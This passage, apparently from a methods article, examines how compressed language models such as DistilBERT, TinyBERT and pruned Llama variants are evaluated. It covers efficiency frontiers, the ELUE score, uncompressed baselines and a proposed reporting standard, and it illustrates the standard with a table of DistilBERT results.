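| ALBERT-base, first 6 layers | 12 | 7.0 | 87.9 |

When models are compared by parameter count, only ALBERT and BERT-base are on the frontier. ALBERT is the smallest of the four models and scores higher than TinyBERT and DistilBERT. When they are compared by number of operations, TinyBERT is also on the frontier because it needs slightly fewer than ALBERT. DistilBERT is on neither frontier because TinyBERT scores 0.7 points higher with the same number of parameters and operations. These differences are small and have no error margins, so another set of fine-tuning runs could change which models are on the frontier.

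ELUE turns such comparisons into a score by measuring how far a model lies above or below a baseline curve:

ELUE score = (1/n) Σ [pᵢ − b(fᵢ)],

where pᵢ is the model's performance at fᵢ operations and b(fᵢ) is the baseline's performance with the same number of operations. DistilBERT gets −2.55. ELUE compares models at equal cost, which GLUE doesn't, but it has no grammar task, so a model could score well after losing most of its ability on CoLA.

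A curve over several levels of compression also shows where performance starts to fall steeply. Gordon and colleagues' pruned BERT lost 1.1 points on average between 40% and 60% sparsity, but 7.7 between 80% and 90%. A paper that tested only 60% would miss this steep drop. The curves of two methods can also cross. On one image network, Blalock and colleagues found that the method that looked best below tenfold compression fell behind at higher levels. They recommend testing at least five levels, such as 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times smaller, and reporting means and standard deviations.

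### The small model that nobody compressed

Someone who needs a small model can also train one from scratch, so a compression method is worth using only if it produces a better model than an uncompressed one that needs the same resources to run and was trained as carefully.

Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Well-Read Students Learn Better*, pre-trained a six-layer BERT of nearly the same size as DistilBERT in the ordinary way, with no larger model to imitate. It averaged 82.8 on six GLUE development sets, while DistilBERT averaged 82.3. DistilBERT's average rises to 83.0 with the QNLI score that Sanh and colleagues later reported, 89.2 instead of 85.5. Either way, the models are at most half a point apart, so DistilBERT's GLUE score is weak evidence that distillation preserved anything that ordinary training wouldn't have provided. The models might differ more on CoLA, which isn't among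 the six tasks.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. A six-layer version of ElasticBERT, the model behind ELUE's baseline curve, scores 89.4, well above DistilBERT and above the full BERT-base. But its developers pre-trained it on about 160 gigabytes of text, far more than BERT had, so the training effort behind these scores isn't equal.

Xu, Lu and colleagues controlled the amount of training text for larger models. They trained a model with the Llama-3.1-8B design on 200 billion word pieces, removed half of the model, and trained what remained on another 50 billion. They compared it with models of the same reduced design trained from scratch, either on the last 50 billion word pieces or on all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests.

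| What they removed | Pruned model | From scratch, 50 billion | From scratch, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron) | 64.4 | 60.7 | 66.2 |
| Part of every layer's width (Minitron) | 66.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Attention heads and other units (FLAP) | 66.5 | 57.7 | 65.1 |
| Single weights (Wanda) | 68.1 | 61.6 | 67.2 |

A pruned model clearly beats one trained from scratch when both get 50 billion word pieces, but this advantage nearly disappears when pruning removes about 80% of the model. Models trained from scratch on all 250 billion beat both Minitron models, but not the model pruned by removing single weights. Xu, Lu and colleagues conclude that longer training can make up for the advantage of structured pruning but not that of finer pruning. FLAP doesn't fit this pattern well, since it removes whole units and still stays 1.4 points ahead.

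Training two models on the same amount of text doesn't always take the same amount of computation either. If computation is roughly proportional to parameters times word pieces, training the 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion word pieces, cutting it to 4.5 billion parameters and training it on another 50 billion word pieces takes about 1.6 times as much computation as training the small model on all 250 billion. But a developer who downloads the trained large model for free only has to do the training on the last 50 billion.

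Researchers also have to decide which resource to hold equal when comparing models. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), large pruned models predicted text better than small unpruned models with about as many remaining parameters. According to the paper, the small models may still be preferable on hardware that can't take advantage of the zeros left by pruning.

### A reporting standard

The following items would let a reader judge both what compression saved and what it damaged.

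| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Every task score, with its guessing floor | An average can look healthy when one task has fallen to the floor. |
| Results from several seeds, with confidence intervals | On small tasks, chance can outweigh the effect of compression. |
| The largest acceptable loss, fixed before testing | Researchers who choose it afterwards can pick one that their model passes. |
| Out-of-distribution results | A model can keep its GLUE score by relying on shortcuts. |
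| Agreement with the original, and between two fine-tunings of the original | Equal scores can hide changed answers, and retraining alone changes some. |
| Measured time, memory and energy on named hardware | Parameters and operations don't reliably predict them. |
| The cost of compressing | A saving on each use may not repay a long training run. |
| Several levels of compression | One level doesn't show how close the model is to a collapse. |
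| An uncompressed small model of equal cost | Its score shows how much the original model contributed. |
| Tasks left out, and why | The missing tasks may be those that compression damages most. |

For example, Movva and colleagues explain that they left out CoLA partly to reduce the work.

### DistilBERT as an example

No single study reports all these results for DistilBERT, so the table below combines several sources. The size, timing and task scores come from Sanh and colleagues, with BERT-base's MNLI and QNLI scores corrected or filled in as before. The HANS scores come from Du and colleagues, and DistilBERT's agreement comes from Xu, Zhou and colleagues.

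Each team fine-tuned its own copies, so the table covers more than one pair of networks. The DistilBERTs scored 82.2, 82.3 and 82.4 on MNLI, which suggests that they were similar, but networks with similar MNLI scores can have very different HANS scores. The last column gives the 95% sampling margin for DistilBERT's score, calculated with the formula for accuracy.

| Measure | Guessing floor | BERT-base | DistilBERT | Margin |
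|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | | 110 million | 66 million | |
| Time for the STS-B development set, one pair at a time, Intel Xeon E5-2690 v3 | | 668 seconds | 410 seconds | not reported |
| CoLA | 0 | 56.3 | 51.3 | unknown |
| SST-2 | 51 | 92.7 | 91.3 | ±1.9 |
| MRPC, if scored by accuracy | 68 | 88.6 | 87.5 | ±3.2 |
| STS-B | 2 | 89.0 | 86.9 | unknown |
| QQP | 63 | 89.6 | 88.5 | ±0.3 |
| MNLI | 35 | 84.7 | 82.2 | ±0.8 |
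| QNLI | 51 | 91.7 | 89.2 | ±0.8 |
| RTE | 53 | 69.3 | 59.9 | ±5.8 |
| WNLI | 56 | 53.5 | 56.3 | not meaningful |
| HANS | 50 | 59.8 | 51.2 | larger than sampling error, because of seeds |
| Agreement with BERT-base on MNLI | | 90.1–93.6, between retrained BERTs | 88.9 | ±0.6 |

Sanh and colleagues measured DistilBERT's time saving on a CPU handling one sentence pair at a time, and they don't report throughput for large batches or speed on a GPU. On an iPhone 7 Plus, a question-answering version of DistilBERT was 71% faster than one based on BERT-base, excluding the time taken to split the text into word pieces. The DistilBERT version took up 207 megabytes, but the paper doesn't give the file size of the BERT-base version.

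Sanh and colleagues also don't report memory use, energy or the spread between runs. They didn't set an acceptable loss in advance, and they tested only one size of DistilBERT. The agreement figure covers only MNLI, so the table doesn't show how many answers changed on RTE or CoLA, where DistilBERT lost the most points. Turc and colleagues' six-layer BERT partly serves as the missing uncompressed baseline, but no one has matched its training to DistilBERT's.

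### The cost of full reporting

Full reporting can take a lot of computation. Movva and colleagues did more than 34,000 fine-tuning runs and still left measuring speed for later. Small research groups may not have the computing power for a tenth as many runs. Testing five sizes of DistilBERT could mean repeating the 90-hour training run for each size.

The noisiest GLUE tasks have small training sets, so repeating them takes little compute. With BERT's usual settings, five runs each on RTE, MRPC, STS-B and CoLA take about 9,600 training updates in total, roughly a quarter of what a single MNLI run takes.

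Testing an MNLI model on HANS needs no further training, and neither does measuring agreement if researchers save both models' answers. The answers to all of GLUE's roughly 70,000 development examples fit in a small file, and publishing that file would let other people calculate agreement and paired confidence intervals. Turc and colleagues planned to release 24 small pre-trained BERTs, and Movva and colleagues later used several of them, so researchers running a GLUE study can often download their uncompressed baseline and only need to fine-tune it.

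A reasonable minimum for a GLUE study would be:

- every task score with its floor, and the reason for any omission
- five seeds on the four small tasks, with the spread
- an acceptable loss chosen before testing
- HANS scores and a file of both models' answers
- one timed run and peak memory use on named hardware
- the best available uncompressed model of similar cost, with a note on any difference in training

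Energy measurements and a full curve could remain optional when they require special equipment or repeated pre-training. Rounding a finished model to several bit widths takes little compute, so studies of that kind of quantization have less reason to omit the curve. Researchers who test only one size or one machine should limit their claims to it, as Dehghani and colleagues advise. For example, Sanh and colleagues' timings support "1.6 times as fast on this processor, one pair at a time", a narrower claim than "60% faster".
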